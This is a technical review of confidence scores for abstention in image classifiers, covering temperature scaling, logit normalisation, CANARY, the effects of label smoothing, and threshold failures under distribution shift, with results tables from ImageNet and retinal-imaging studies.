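A new confidence formula matters only if it ranks inputs differently. One version of the DOCTOR method rejects an input when $(1-\text{MSP})/\text{MSP}$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. This is the same as rejecting it when MSP falls below $1/(1+\gamma)$, so the method ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. The DOCTOR paper nevertheless reported different results for the two. Cattelan and Silva say this is probably because it checked too few thresholds.

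### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. It never changes which class has the highest probability, but with three or more classes it can change how MSP ranks inputs. With two classes it cannot change the ranking, because MSP then depends only on the gap between the two logits.

| Logits | Gap between the two largest | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=0.5$ |
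|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2.5, −10 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 3, 1.9, 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The top-row input has one strong alternative to the predicted class, and the bottom-row input has two weaker ones. At a temperature of 1, the two weaker alternatives have slightly more combined probability than the strong one. Lowering the temperature reduces the probability of weak alternatives faster than that of strong ones, and below about 0.87 the bottom-row prediction has the higher confidence. As the temperature approaches zero, the confidence ranking approaches the ranking by the gap between the two largest logits.

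The best temperature depends on the goal. For calibration, researchers usually choose the one that maximizes the likelihood of the tuning images' correct labels. Cattelan and Silva instead tried temperatures from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the lowest AURC. The chosen temperature was usually below 1. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, plain MSP had an NAURC (the AURC rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one) of 0.440. The calibration temperature lowered it to 0.351 and the AURC temperature to 0.196.

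However, the calibration temperature gave the lowest expected calibration error in their experiments, at 3.0%, compared with 10.4% for the AURC temperature and 13.1% for plain MSP. A user who needs both good probabilities and good abstention could therefore keep both temperatures for the same checkpoint.

### Logit normalisation

Cattelan and Silva also proposed a score that does not use the softmax at all:

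1. Subtract the mean of all logits, $\bar z$, from each logit.
2. Compute the $p$-norm of the centred logits: raise their absolute values to the power $p$, add them up and take the $p$-th root.
3. Divide the largest centred logit by this norm. The result is the confidence score.
4. Repeat with other values of $p$ and keep the one with the lowest AURC on the tuning images. Whole numbers up to 10 are enough.
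5. If even the best $p$ brings no real improvement over MSP, use MSP.

As a formula, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{\max_k\,(z_k-\bar z)}{\left(\sum_j |z_j-\bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives one image logits of 12, 10 and 9, and another image logits of 14, 12 and 11, with all other logits at zero. MSP is about 0.84 for both. With $p=5$, the normalised score is 0.906 for the first image and 0.893 for the second. The gaps between the large logits are the same, but the second image scores lower because its second- and third-largest logits are larger fractions of the largest one. For the second-largest logit, the fraction is 12/14 compared with 10/12 for the first image.

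A variant applies a softmax to the normalised logits and uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the confidence score. This amounts to giving each image its own temperature, but it requires tuning both $p$ and an overall temperature. Normalisation also works for a model that outputs only probabilities, because log-probabilities differ from the logits by a constant for each image, and centring removes that constant.

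### Results for 84 ImageNet classifiers

Cattelan and Silva applied these methods to all of torchvision's ImageNet classifiers and some from timm, 84 in total. They tuned the scores on 5,000 validation images, tested them on the other 45,000, and repeated this with ten random splits. The splits do not capture variation between training runs.

The effects can differ greatly between classifiers, as the NAURC values in the table show for two of them. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the lowest AUROC in the survey by Galil and colleagues, while VGG16 is much less accurate but already works well with MSP.

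| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| MSP with temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

With MSP, VGG16 appears far better than EfficientNet-V2-XL at ranking its predictions. When each network uses its best confidence score from the table, the order reverses, because VGG16 stays at 0.184 while EfficientNet-V2-XL improves to 0.169. The order also reverses by AUROC, where EfficientNet-V2-XL rises from 0.773 to 0.874, compared with 0.866 for VGG16. A comparison that uses only MSP therefore tests each checkpoint together with a score that may not suit it.

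Normalisation considerably improved 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the other 26, none of the methods was clearly better than MSP. The next table gives the average reduction in NAURC over all 84 classifiers for different numbers of tuning images. Reductions of 0.01 or less count as zero. This makes the averages slightly optimistic, because it assumes users always know when to go back to MSP.

| Confidence score | 5,000 images | 1,000 images | 500 images |
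|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| MSP with temperature tuned for AURC | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| MSP from normalised logits | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.067 |

The largest normalised logit works almost as well with 500 tuning images as with 5,000, because it has only one setting, $p$. That setting needs little tuning, since using $p=5$ for every model gives an average reduction of 0.068, although $p=2$, the ordinary Euclidean length, gives only 0.015. The gap between the two largest logits has no setting to tune and still achieves about 80% of the best average reduction.

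The individual results are consistent with the training records. In torchvision's ResNet family, NAURC with MSP jumps where the training recipe changes, and the jump disappears when Cattelan and Silva compute MSP from normalised logits.

| Model | torchvision recipe | NAURC with MSP | NAURC with MSP from normalised logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | older | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| ResNet-34 | older | 0.191 | 0.191 |
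| ResNet-50 | newer | 0.322 | 0.170 |
| ResNet-101 | newer | 0.263 | 0.169 |
| ResNet-152 | newer | 0.256 | 0.162 |

NAURC now improves steadily with depth. ShuffleNet V2 changes in a similar way. Its two smallest models improve by less than 0.01, while the two largest, which PyTorch trained with softened labels, improve from 0.286 to 0.196 and from 0.282 to 0.179. Older architectures such as AlexNet, VGG, SqueezeNet and DenseNet also improve by less than 0.01. Inception v3, whose 2016 paper introduced label smoothing, is an exception. Its NAURC falls from 0.230 to 0.180 when the score is the largest normalised logit.

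When the logits are normalised, a classifier's AURC depends almost entirely on its accuracy. For example, ConvNeXt-Base and EfficientNet-B6 have nearly equal accuracies of 84.06% and 84.00%. With MSP, the AURCs implied by their NAURCs are about 0.057 and 0.047, a difference of 21%. With normalised logits, both AURCs are about 0.037 and differ by less than 2%.

This is a strong result, but part of it follows from the definition of AURC. If all classifiers have roughly the same NAURC, their AURCs can differ only through their error rates. The 84 classifiers also range in accuracy from about 57% to 89%, a range wide enough that accuracy would mostly determine AURC even if ranking quality varied somewhat. The result still means that, after tuning the score, users can usually pick the most accurate classifier.

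### Underconfidence

Cattelan and Silva found that networks giving many predictions a maximum softmax probability above 0.999 usually gained little from normalisation, while less confident networks gained the most. They had expected the opposite, because they thought normalisation would work by correcting overconfidence.

They suggest that these networks assign too much probability to very unlikely classes. Each such class gets little, but with 1,000 classes the total can be large enough to affect MSP. For EfficientNet-B3, they compared the combined weight of all classes ranked 100th or lower with the weight of the second-ranked class. The ratio was about 2 in the ordinary softmax, 0.005 after temperature tuning, and 0.024 in the normalised score.

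This account explains why such different formulas help the same classifiers: they all give more influence to the largest logits. Temperature scaling and normalisation are also closely related mathematically. If $z_1$ is the largest logit and $e^{\mathbf z}$ the list of exponentiated logits, then

$$\text{MSP}(\mathbf z/T)=\left(\frac{e^{z_1}}{\lVert e^{\mathbf z}\rVert_{1/T}}\right)^{1/T}.$$

The outer power does not affect the ranking, so temperature scaling ranks inputs by a normalised score with $p=1/T$, applied to exponentiated logits. According to Cattelan and Silva, leaving out the exponential has an advantage because, after centring, most small logits are close to zero and contribute almost nothing to the norm. Temperature scaling can suppress them only with a low temperature, which may also suppress larger logits that carry useful information.

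However, as Xia and colleagues point out, low confidence alone does not cause a poor ranking. The underconfidence explanation is incomplete because it does not cover what differs between correct and wrong predictions.

### Reversing the effect of label smoothing

Xia and colleagues start from that difference. Label smoothing suppresses the largest logit unevenly, so this logit tends to be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones with a similar maximum softmax probability (MSP). Logit normalisation can use this information.

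Their argument relies on an inequality. For any list of positive logits $\mathbf v$ that are not all equal, any $p\ge 1$ and any $\eta>0$,

$$\frac{\max_k v_k}{\lVert\mathbf v\rVert_p}>\frac{\max_k v_k+\eta}{\lVert\mathbf v+\eta\mathbf 1\rVert_p}.$$

Adding $\eta$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the normalised score. Among predictions with equal MSP, normalisation therefore lowers the confidence of those with higher logits. In a network trained with label smoothing, the predictions with higher logits are more often wrong.

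For a ResNet-50 trained with a smoothing strength of 0.2, Xia and colleagues grouped test images by MSP and found that the normalised score generally fell as the largest logit rose. They also normalised the logits of the ImageNet and Cityscapes networks from their smoothing experiments, choosing $p$ on held-out images. This brought the risk-coverage curves of the smoothed networks close to those of the ordinary networks. The curves of the ordinary networks, whose largest logits add little information about errors beyond MSP, barely changed.

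The inequality does not apply directly to the method, however, because the centring step cancels any constant added to all logits. It can help explain the result only if the few large logits rise together while the hundreds of small ones stay about the same, as in the example with logits of 12 and 14. Xia and colleagues argue that this is close to what happens, since the norm depends mostly on about ten large logits.

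Xia and colleagues also leave the effect of Mixup to future work. Label smoothing may not be necessary for normalisation to help, either. Cattelan and Silva trained a VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, cropping and flipping, and don't mention softening the labels, yet normalisation still gave the best result. But Xia and colleagues found no benefit for a DenseNet trained on the same data without smoothing. Neither explanation accounts for this difference.

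Some errors also remain confident after normalisation. In one Cityscapes street scene, a large misclassified area was still among the most confident predictions, both for the network trained with label smoothing and for the one trained without it. The two networks made largely the same confident mistakes there, so label smoothing was probably not the main cause.

The two explanations may partly describe the same thing. The probability not assigned to the predicted class is split between close rivals and the long tail of unlikely classes. If the tail's logits stay about the same, a higher largest logit leaves less probability for the tail, so the close rivals must have more for MSP to stay the same. A high largest logit at a given MSP is therefore a sign of a close rival. Normalisation and low temperatures both reduce the influence of the tail, so both lower the confidence of such a prediction.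 This would explain why temperature scaling achieves about 84% of normalisation's average gain, even though adding a constant to all logits does not change its scores.

A direct test would compare the two methods on networks that differ only in label smoothing and measure how far temperature scaling alone can undo the damage.

### CANARY: adding a distance between features

Other methods look beyond the logits to the network's features, the numbers that its last layer turns into logits. CANARY, introduced by Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, combines MSP with a measure of how typical an image's features are for the predicted class. It does not retrain the network:

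1. Collect the features of all training images that the network classifies correctly. Use principal component analysis to find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove those directions. What remains of each image's features is its residual.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert MSP and the distance to a common scale by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images. The MSP value $s_m$ is the share of those images with a lower MSP, and the distance value $s_r$ is the share with a larger distance.
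4. Combine the two as $w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$, choosing the weight $w$ that gives the best AUROC on ordinary validation images.

A distance that works well alone may add little when combined with MSP. Shin and Kim found that comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all classes together, raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 percentage points on ViT-B/16. When they combined the distance with MSP, the gain was only about 0.2 points. They conclude that MSP already contains most of what the distance captures about classes. Comparing with the predicted class still helped on ImageNet-A, where comparing with all classes could make the combined score worse than MSP alone.

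The main comparison covers five checkpoints and 77 shifted test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in ImageNet-C. The table gives the average E-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, and the AUROC of MSP on the ordinary validation set.

| Checkpoint | AUROC of MSP, ordinary images | E-AURC with MSP | E-AURC with CANARY | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 0.4 |
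| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 4.5 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 74.2 | 66.6 | 7.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 87.5 | 78.0 | 9.5 |

CANARY helps more when MSP ranks the ordinary images worse, a pattern Shin and Kim call the headroom law. E-AURC's dependence on accuracy does not explain the pattern, because the five checkpoints fall in the same order when ranked by their gains in AUROC, which range from 0.08 to 0.88 percentage points.

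CANARY is also unlikely to do much worse than MSP. It matched or improved on MSP's E-AURC in 382 of 385 combinations of checkpoint and test set, and was only slightly worse in the other three. This is partly because tuning sets its weight $w$ to 0.95 on ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, where the distance adds little, so the combined score stays close to MSP. On EfficientNet-B4, $w$ is 0.70, which gives the distance more weight.

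### Two versions of ViT-B/16

To check whether the architecture causes the pattern, Shin and Kim tested another ViT-B/16 checkpoint. The two checkpoints have the same architecture and ImageNet-21k pretraining but differ in their fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| Checkpoint in timm | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP, ordinary images | CANARY's gain in AUROC, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 84.5% | 0.878 | 0.08 points |
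| augreg2 | 85.1% | 0.865 | 0.42 points |

The augreg weights come from Google Research, and Ross Wightman converted them for timm, according to Hugging Face's *vit base timm int8 litert*. For augreg2, Wightman started from the same researchers' pretrained network and fine-tuned it again with additional augmentation and regularisation. This description comes from ATYUN's translated copy of the model card, *vit_base_patch16_224.augreg2_in21k_ft_in1k 的模型卡片*, and is too general to show whether the changes included label smoothing, Mixup or CutMix.

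The new fine-tuning raised accuracy but made MSP worse at ranking errors, as label smoothing did in controlled experiments. CANARY's gain is about five times as large on this version as on the earlier one. The contrast is even stronger on ObjectNet, where the gain is 1.04 points on the new version and almost zero on the earlier one.

Shin and Kim conclude that CANARY's gain comes mainly from the quality of MSP. The comparison rules out architecture as the cause, but it does not isolate MSP. Fine-tuning changes the features as well as the logits, so the distance may also be more informative in one version than in the other. Testing both distances without MSP would help separate these effects.

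### A missing baseline

Shin and Kim compare CANARY with 19 other scores, including the largest logit and several feature distances. Neither the main comparison nor the appendices include temperature scaling or logit normalisation. This omission matters most for the checkpoints with the largest gains, because MSP works worst on them and a simpler correction might recover part of the improvement.

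They argue that a score computed from the logits misses the same changes in the features that MSP misses. MSP reduces all the features to one number, so on ViT-B/16 a small change in 767 of 768 directions does not affect it. But they also point out that a last layer with more classes than features can preserve all the information in the features. In such a network, MSP loses the information, but another score computed from the logits could still use it.

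Results for EfficientNet-B4 suggest how much a simpler method could achieve. Cattelan and Silva reduced its NAURC on ordinary images from 0.298 to 0.165 by using the largest normalised logit as the confidence score. At the model's error rate of 16.6%, this is equivalent to reducing E-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, from about 45 to 25. CANARY reduced that measure by 9.5 on the same architecture.

These two reductions are not directly comparable, because CANARY's is an average over shifted images. Cattelan and Silva found that gains from normalisation carry over to shifted images, but they used different tests. Both studies may have used the same weights, since torchvision copied its original EfficientNet-B4 weights from timm. But the studies report accuracies of 83.4% and 82.7%, so they probably prepared the images differently.

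CANARY might still improve the ranking after normalisation, because its distance uses stored features of training images, which a formula based only on a single image's logits cannot use. A researcher could test this by replacing MSP in CANARY with the largest normalised logit, retuning the weight and checking whether the distance still helps. The result matters in practice because CANARY's reference data for ViT-B/16 take up about 0.6 GB, whereas normalisation stores only the chosen value of $p$.

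### How the choice of checkpoints affects the reported gain

CANARY would have seemed hardly worth using if Shin and Kim had tested only their main ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, and much more useful if they had tested only Swin-B and EfficientNet-B4. The average gain for a new score therefore depends on which checkpoints are tested as well as on the score itself.

The average benefit of logit normalisation also depends on which recipes are included, so different averages can all be correct. It reduces NAURC by an average of 0.069 over all 84 classifiers, but by about 0.10 over the 58 that clearly benefit. On a collection of VGG networks, the average reduction would be close to zero.

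How well MSP works depends on more than the architecture. The ResNet-50 that Shin and Kim tested appears to have been trained with the longest recipe by Wightman and colleagues, since its timm tag and accuracy match. MSP ranks this checkpoint's predictions well but those of torchvision's newer ResNet-50 poorly, although both recipes use label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix. Softened labels alone therefore do not determine how well MSP works. The recipes' different loss functions or other settings could explain the difference.

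CANARY's small gain on the timm version may therefore be weak evidence about ResNet-50s in general. The checkpoints that Xia and colleagues trained with different smoothing strengths would allow a clean test. If CANARY's gain grew with smoothing but disappeared once the logits were normalised, CANARY would mostly be correcting a problem caused by the training recipe.

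## Tests on shifted data

Most of the results so far come from test images that resemble the training images. In use, a classifier also meets new cameras, poor lighting and unfamiliar versions of the classes it knows. Researchers who test selective classifiers on such images may want to find out three different things:

- whether the confidence scores get worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones
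- whether the methods and models that did best on ordinary images still do best
- whether a confidence threshold chosen on ordinary images still gives the accuracy that the operator wanted

On shifted data, a score can rank predictions almost as well as before while its threshold no longer keeps the error rate of accepted predictions within the target, just because more of the predictions are wrong.

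Early work on shifted data looked mainly at calibration. The best-known study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, compared several methods on increasingly corrupted images. Cattelan and Silva cite it as evidence that shift can harm calibration, especially after temperature scaling. The problem with temperature scaling is unsurprising, because researchers fit the temperature on uncorrupted images. But a badly calibrated score can still rank predictions well, so Cattelan and Silva tested abstention separately.

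### Ranking on shifted images

Rabanser and Papernot describe the cost of bad ranking with a simple difference. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true chance that the classifier is right about input $x$. At coverage $c$, the best possible rule accepts the set $A_c^*$ of inputs with the highest $\eta$, while the real classifier accepts some other set $A_c$ of the same size. The ranking error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)=\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\mid X\in A_c^*]-\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\mid X\in A_c].$$

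If the classifier accepts half of the inputs and is right on 95% of them, but the best possible choice of half would give 98% accuracy, the ranking error at 50% coverage is three percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot give distribution shift its own term in the gap between a real selective classifier and one with perfect ordering. They bound this term by

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}(c)\le\sup_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[f]\right|,$$

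where $\mathcal{H}$ is a class of functions. The right-hand side is the largest difference that any of these functions has between its average on the training data and its average on the test data. They infer that larger shifts lead to wider gaps. The inequality by itself only sets a ceiling, however. A large difference between two datasets allows a wide gap but does not force one, and a shift towards easier images could even narrow it.

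Their experiments provide the actual evidence that the gap grows. They used three kinds of test data:

- a toy dataset called two moons, in which the points of two classes form interlocking crescents, with the test points sheared, rotated or moved
- CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 test images with artificial damage at several strengths
- Camelyon17, with tissue images from a new hospital

As the shift became stronger, the accuracy-coverage curve fell further below the curve for perfect ordering. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer picks out the easy inputs, and that classifiers become confidently wrong. They recommend combining abstention with a more robust ranking or a method that detects shift.

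But the gap can widen even if the ranking has not got worse, because its area over all coverages, the excess AURC (E-AURC), depends on accuracy. Suppose that a classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 30% while its normalised AURC (NAURC) stays at 0.2, so that by this measure the ranking is as good as before. Its E-AURC still grows from about 0.010 to 0.050.

Cattelan and Silva used NAURC, which reduces this problem. They tested their 84 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNetV2, and six of them on ImageNet-C. For each classifier, they used only 5,000 ordinary validation images to choose between MSP and the largest normalised logit and to tune the norm. They left the corrupted copies of those images out of the ImageNet-C tests.

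All the classifiers had a clearly higher, and so worse, NAURC on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. Cattelan and Silva attribute this to the fall in accuracy. Less accurate classifiers tend to have a higher NAURC on ordinary images, and the same relationship held on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C. A classifier that becomes less accurate on shifted images therefore also ranks its predictions less well.

This correlation does not show that lower accuracy causes the worse ranking, since blur or noise in the images could harm both at once. It still suggests that researchers should compare the ranking on shifted images with that of equally accurate classifiers before attributing the worse ranking to the confidence score.

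Cattelan and Silva also measured how often one ResNet-50 would have to abstain to regain its original accuracy of 80.84%. The table gives the largest coverage at that accuracy. The ImageNet-C figures are averages over all 15 types of corruption at the second of five strengths. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| | ImageNet-C, level 2 | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 58.9% | 69.8% |
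| Coverage with MSP | 52.3% | 76.2% |
| Coverage with MSP and tuned temperature | 55.9% | 76.2% |
| Coverage with largest normalised logit | 58.6% | 78.7% |
| Coverage with perfect ranking | 72.9% | 86.3% |

Coverage with MSP falls by almost half on the damaged images. It would fall by 27% even with a perfect ranking, because too few predictions are correct to fill a larger set at the required accuracy. Normalisation recovers 6.3 of the 20.6 points between MSP and perfect ranking. The tuned temperature helps on the damaged images but makes no difference on ImageNetV2.

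The accuracy of this ResNet-50 matches that of torchvision's newer weights, for which MSP works poorly even on unshifted images. Normalisation therefore helps under shift partly because it corrects this existing problem.

At the highest level of damage, the same ResNet-50 is 26.5% accurate. If its predictions stay the same, even a confidence score that ranks the images perfectly could restore the original accuracy for at most 33% of them.

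### Whether the same methods and models stay ahead

After tuning, the classifiers' NAURC on ImageNetV2 was almost linear in their NAURC on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.983. The improvements over MSP also carried over, so a classifier that gained a lot from normalisation on ImageNet gained about as much on ImageNetV2. ImageNet results are therefore a good guide for choosing among these classifiers on ImageNetV2.

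This result has two limits. The 84 classifiers range from AlexNet to large recent networks, and across such a wide range the correlation can be high even if classifiers with similar scores swap ranks. ImageNetV2 is also a mild shift, and drawings or medical images from another hospital could change the ranking more.

Xia and colleagues show that a training recipe can have a larger effect when the test images include drawings. They tested the two ImageNet classifiers from their label-smoothing experiments on a combined set of 40,000 ordinary photographs and 50,889 drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. For each classifier, a single MSP threshold accepted the most confident 10% of the set, or about 9,090 images. The table shows how many of the accepted images were drawings and how many were misclassified.

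| Smoothing strength | ResNet-50: drawings accepted | Errors on drawings | Errors on photographs | ViT-S/16: drawings accepted | Errors on drawings | Errors on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 74 | 94 | 559 | 35 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 296 | 174 | 859 | 102 | 158 |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 549 | 225 | 1,161 | 161 | 196 |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 647 | 258 | 1,470 | 294 | 254 |

For ResNet-50, a smoothing strength of 0.3 raises the number of accepted errors on drawings from 74 to 647, nearly nine times as many, while accepted errors on photographs rise less than threefold. Even the usual strength of 0.1 quadruples the accepted errors on drawings. But smoothing lowers ResNet-50's error rate on the combined set when the network answers everything, so comparing accuracy alone would favour the smoothed network.

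Xia and colleagues explain that smoothing suppresses the largest logit unevenly. The networks have learned to classify photographs well but drawings poorly, so smoothing lowers the confidence of many correct predictions on photographs but not of incorrect predictions on drawings.

The counts depend on both how many drawings a network accepts and how often it misclassifies the ones it accepts. ResNet-50 with the strongest smoothing accepts about twice as many drawings as the unsmoothed network, and its error rate on accepted drawings is about four times as high, at 27.4% compared with 6.4%. The error rate on accepted photographs also rises, from 1.2% to 3.8%, a relative increase not much smaller than the one on drawings. For ViT-S/16, the error rate on accepted images rises by a factor of about 3.2 for both drawings and photographs.

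Shift therefore enlarges the effect of label smoothing mainly in absolute terms. More drawings get past the threshold, and tripling the error rate adds far more errors when it starts at 6% than when it starts at 1%. The absolute number of errors is what matters to an operator. However, the similar ratios are a reason not to assume that label smoothing works differently on unfamiliar images.

In these experiments, the unsmoothed network had the better ranking with and without the drawings. The order of confidence scores can also reverse. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a score that measures how stable a prediction is. They change each image slightly in six ways:

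- a rotation of two degrees
- higher brightness
- higher contrast
- a little noise
- a little blur
- JPEG compression

The score rises when the predicted class stays the same and when its probability hardly moves.

On ordinary images, the stability score was worse than MSP in every family of models. For convolutional networks whose pretrained layers stayed fixed, its AUROC was 0.057 lower on average, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. But on CIFAR-10 images with noise, it did better than the gap between the two largest logits. This advantage did not extend to kinds of shift absent from training.

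Kalita and Singh give a reason for the reversal. A small change to an image can flip the prediction only if it moves the logits enough to close the gap between the two largest. The original logits already contain that gap, so stability adds information only if correct and wrong predictions with the same logits respond differently to the changes. On ordinary images they hardly differ. Among predictions with a similar gap, the size of the logit movement separated correct predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.515. On noisy images, the noise can raise the confidence of a wrong prediction, and a slight blur may then remove the noise and reveal the problem.

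The stability score would have looked promising if it had been tested only on noisy images, and would have been rejected if it had been tested only on ordinary ones. Some of the six changes, such as noise and blur, resemble the damage in the test images, which may have helped the score. Kalita and Singh recommend the score only when an operator already knows that something is corrupting the model's confidence.

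In a cited benchmark of medical images under distribution shift, no score was best in every setting. FD-Shifts produced similar results across its datasets, and the gain from CANARY on shifted images depended strongly on the checkpoint. A claim that one score is best under shift therefore needs to specify both the shift and the model.

### Thresholds from ordinary images

Cattelan and Silva's coverage figures hold only if the operator knows where to put the threshold. Finding the threshold at which a ResNet-50 regains 80.84% accuracy requires labels for the damaged images, but an operator normally sets the threshold beforehand, without such labels.

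Methods that guarantee a maximum risk do not solve this problem, because the guarantee assumes unshifted data. *ShiftGuard* applies a method similar to Geifman and El-Yaniv's to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with entropy as the score and 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold. With a 5% risk limit, the network classified 84.8% of the test images with an error rate of 2.05%. *ShiftGuard* excludes arbitrary shifts from the guarantee and contains no tests on shifted data.

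Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, show what can happen when the population changes. They trained networks to recognise nine conditions, using retinal photographs from two hospitals in Bangladesh. Their classifier averages the probabilities of three networks, which started from ImageNet weights in timm, and uses MSP to decide when to abstain.

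Sourav and colleagues chose a threshold that gave 95% accuracy on their own validation images. They then applied it unchanged to their own test images and to two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD. The last two columns are calculated from the other three.

| Test images | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers | Correct predictions above the threshold | Wrong predictions above the threshold |
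|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospitals | 90.9% | 88% | 94.7% | 92% | 51% |
| JSIEC | 77.3% | 67% | 85.0% | 74% | 44% |
| RFMiD | 57.5% | 59% | 66.5% | 68% | 47% |

The threshold was meant to limit errors to one in twenty answers. On images from the same hospitals, it almost met this target, and the small shortfall could easily be due to chance, especially because the threshold had no safety margin. On the two outside collections, it missed the target by 10 and 28 percentage points. The larger miss was on RFMiD, where a third of the answers were wrong.

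The last two columns help explain why. If $r$ is the error rate without abstention, and the threshold lets through a share $w$ of the wrong predictions and a share $g$ of the correct ones, the selective risk is

$$\frac{r\,w}{r\,w+(1-r)\,g}.$$

The model made many more wrong predictions on the outside images than on the internal ones, but a wrong prediction was no more likely to pass the threshold. If $w$ and $g$ had stayed at their internal values of 51% and 92%, the accuracy of the answers would still have fallen to about 86% on JSIEC and 71% on RFMiD. The rest of the loss came from correct predictions that were no longer confident enough to pass.

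The internal share of 51% is based on only about 60 errors, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, the calculation qualifies the idea that classifiers become confidently wrong under shift. This classifier made more errors under shift, and about the same share of them passed the threshold as before, which was enough to make it miss its accuracy target.

A safety margin like the one in *ShiftGuard* would help only with small shifts. The observed error rate in *ShiftGuard* was 2.05%, so it could increase by a factor of about 2.4 before reaching the 5% limit. In the eye study, the error rate among the answers rose nearly threefold on JSIEC and more than sixfold on RFMiD.

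A threshold can also fail to transfer even when ranking improves. Sourav and colleagues added a network for the optic disc, the part of the retina where glaucoma shows. On REFUGE, another external collection, this raised the AUROC for telling glaucoma from healthy eyes from 0.807 to 0.885. They then set a glaucoma threshold at which 90% of healthy eyes in the internal validation images were correctly classified as healthy. On REFUGE, the same threshold gave only 26%. This threshold is for choosing between two diagnoses, not for abstaining, but it failed for a similar reason, because the scores of healthy eyes moved towards glaucoma with the new camera.

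An operator can notice some of these problems without labels. In the eye study, coverage fell from 88% to 67% and 59%, which is a clear warning, but an operator can't tell from coverage how many of the remaining answers are wrong. Using labels from RFMiD, Sourav and colleagues calculated that the classifier reaches 90% accuracy there only if it answers no more than 14% of the images. On JSIEC, the limit is about 52%.

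Kalita and Singh propose a guarantee that needs no labels, so an operator could set it up with images from the new source. It limits how often the method certifies a prediction as stable when one of the six small alterations would change it. But stable predictions can still be wrong. On OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans, their models kept the same prediction for 91% to 94% of the altered copies but classified only 57% to 66% of the original scans correctly. The stability figures are also slightly too high, because the small rotation has no effect on images this tiny. To check accuracy on a new source, the operator still has to label some of its images and set the threshold again.

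### Other differences between test sets

Shifted test sets differ from ordinary ones in appearance, and also in ways that favour particular models or change what the metrics mean.

ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which affects measures of abstention as well as accuracy. A network that made the same mistakes as that ResNet-50 would misclassify every image, so its selective risk would be 100% at every coverage and its AUROC would be undefined. Networks with similar weaknesses come closest to this extreme. A vision transformer's advantage over a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A therefore comes partly from how the images were chosen. Researchers can compare architectures more fairly on a dataset built without using a model to select images, such as ImageNet-Sketch.

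Whether a test set is shifted depends on the training data of each checkpoint. The drawings in ImageNet-Sketch are a shift for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. A huge collection of web images, however, probably includes many drawings and perhaps some of the test images. If a network pretrained on such a collection abstains better on ImageNet-Sketch, this may just be because its shift is smaller.

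Sourav and colleagues tested RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal photographs, but did not check whether its pretraining data overlapped with their outside collections. Any overlap gave it no visible advantage, since it was less accurate than their three-network classifier on JSIEC and RFMiD. If it had been more accurate, they could not have told whether the cause was its training method or its earlier exposure to the test images.

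In OCTMNIST, 47% of the training and validation scans show healthy eyes and only 8% show drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. The official test set contains equal numbers of all four classes, so anyone who uses the official split is testing under a shift in class proportions, even if they don't mean to. Models trained on these data made many stable but wrong predictions. Kalita and Singh found that correcting for the class proportions removed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and average stability.

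Such corrections do not help on every dataset. Sourav and colleagues estimated the new class proportions from unlabelled images and adjusted the probabilities. For their three-network classifier, this reduced E-AURC from 0.056 to 0.036 on JSIEC but increased it from 0.058 to 0.085 on RFMiD. In this version of the test, the classifier could name only conditions that the outside labels also include. The adjustment assumes that images of each class look the same in both sources, which can easily be false when the camera differs.

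Restricting the answers a classifier may give has a large effect of its own. Sourav and colleagues matched only the labels with an exact counterpart, which left seven of their nine conditions for each outside collection. Glaucoma is not one of the seven for RFMiD, so if the classifier may still choose from all nine, every RFMiD image it labels as glaucoma counts as an error. The table gives the AUROC of the confidence score with all nine answers permitted and with only the seven.

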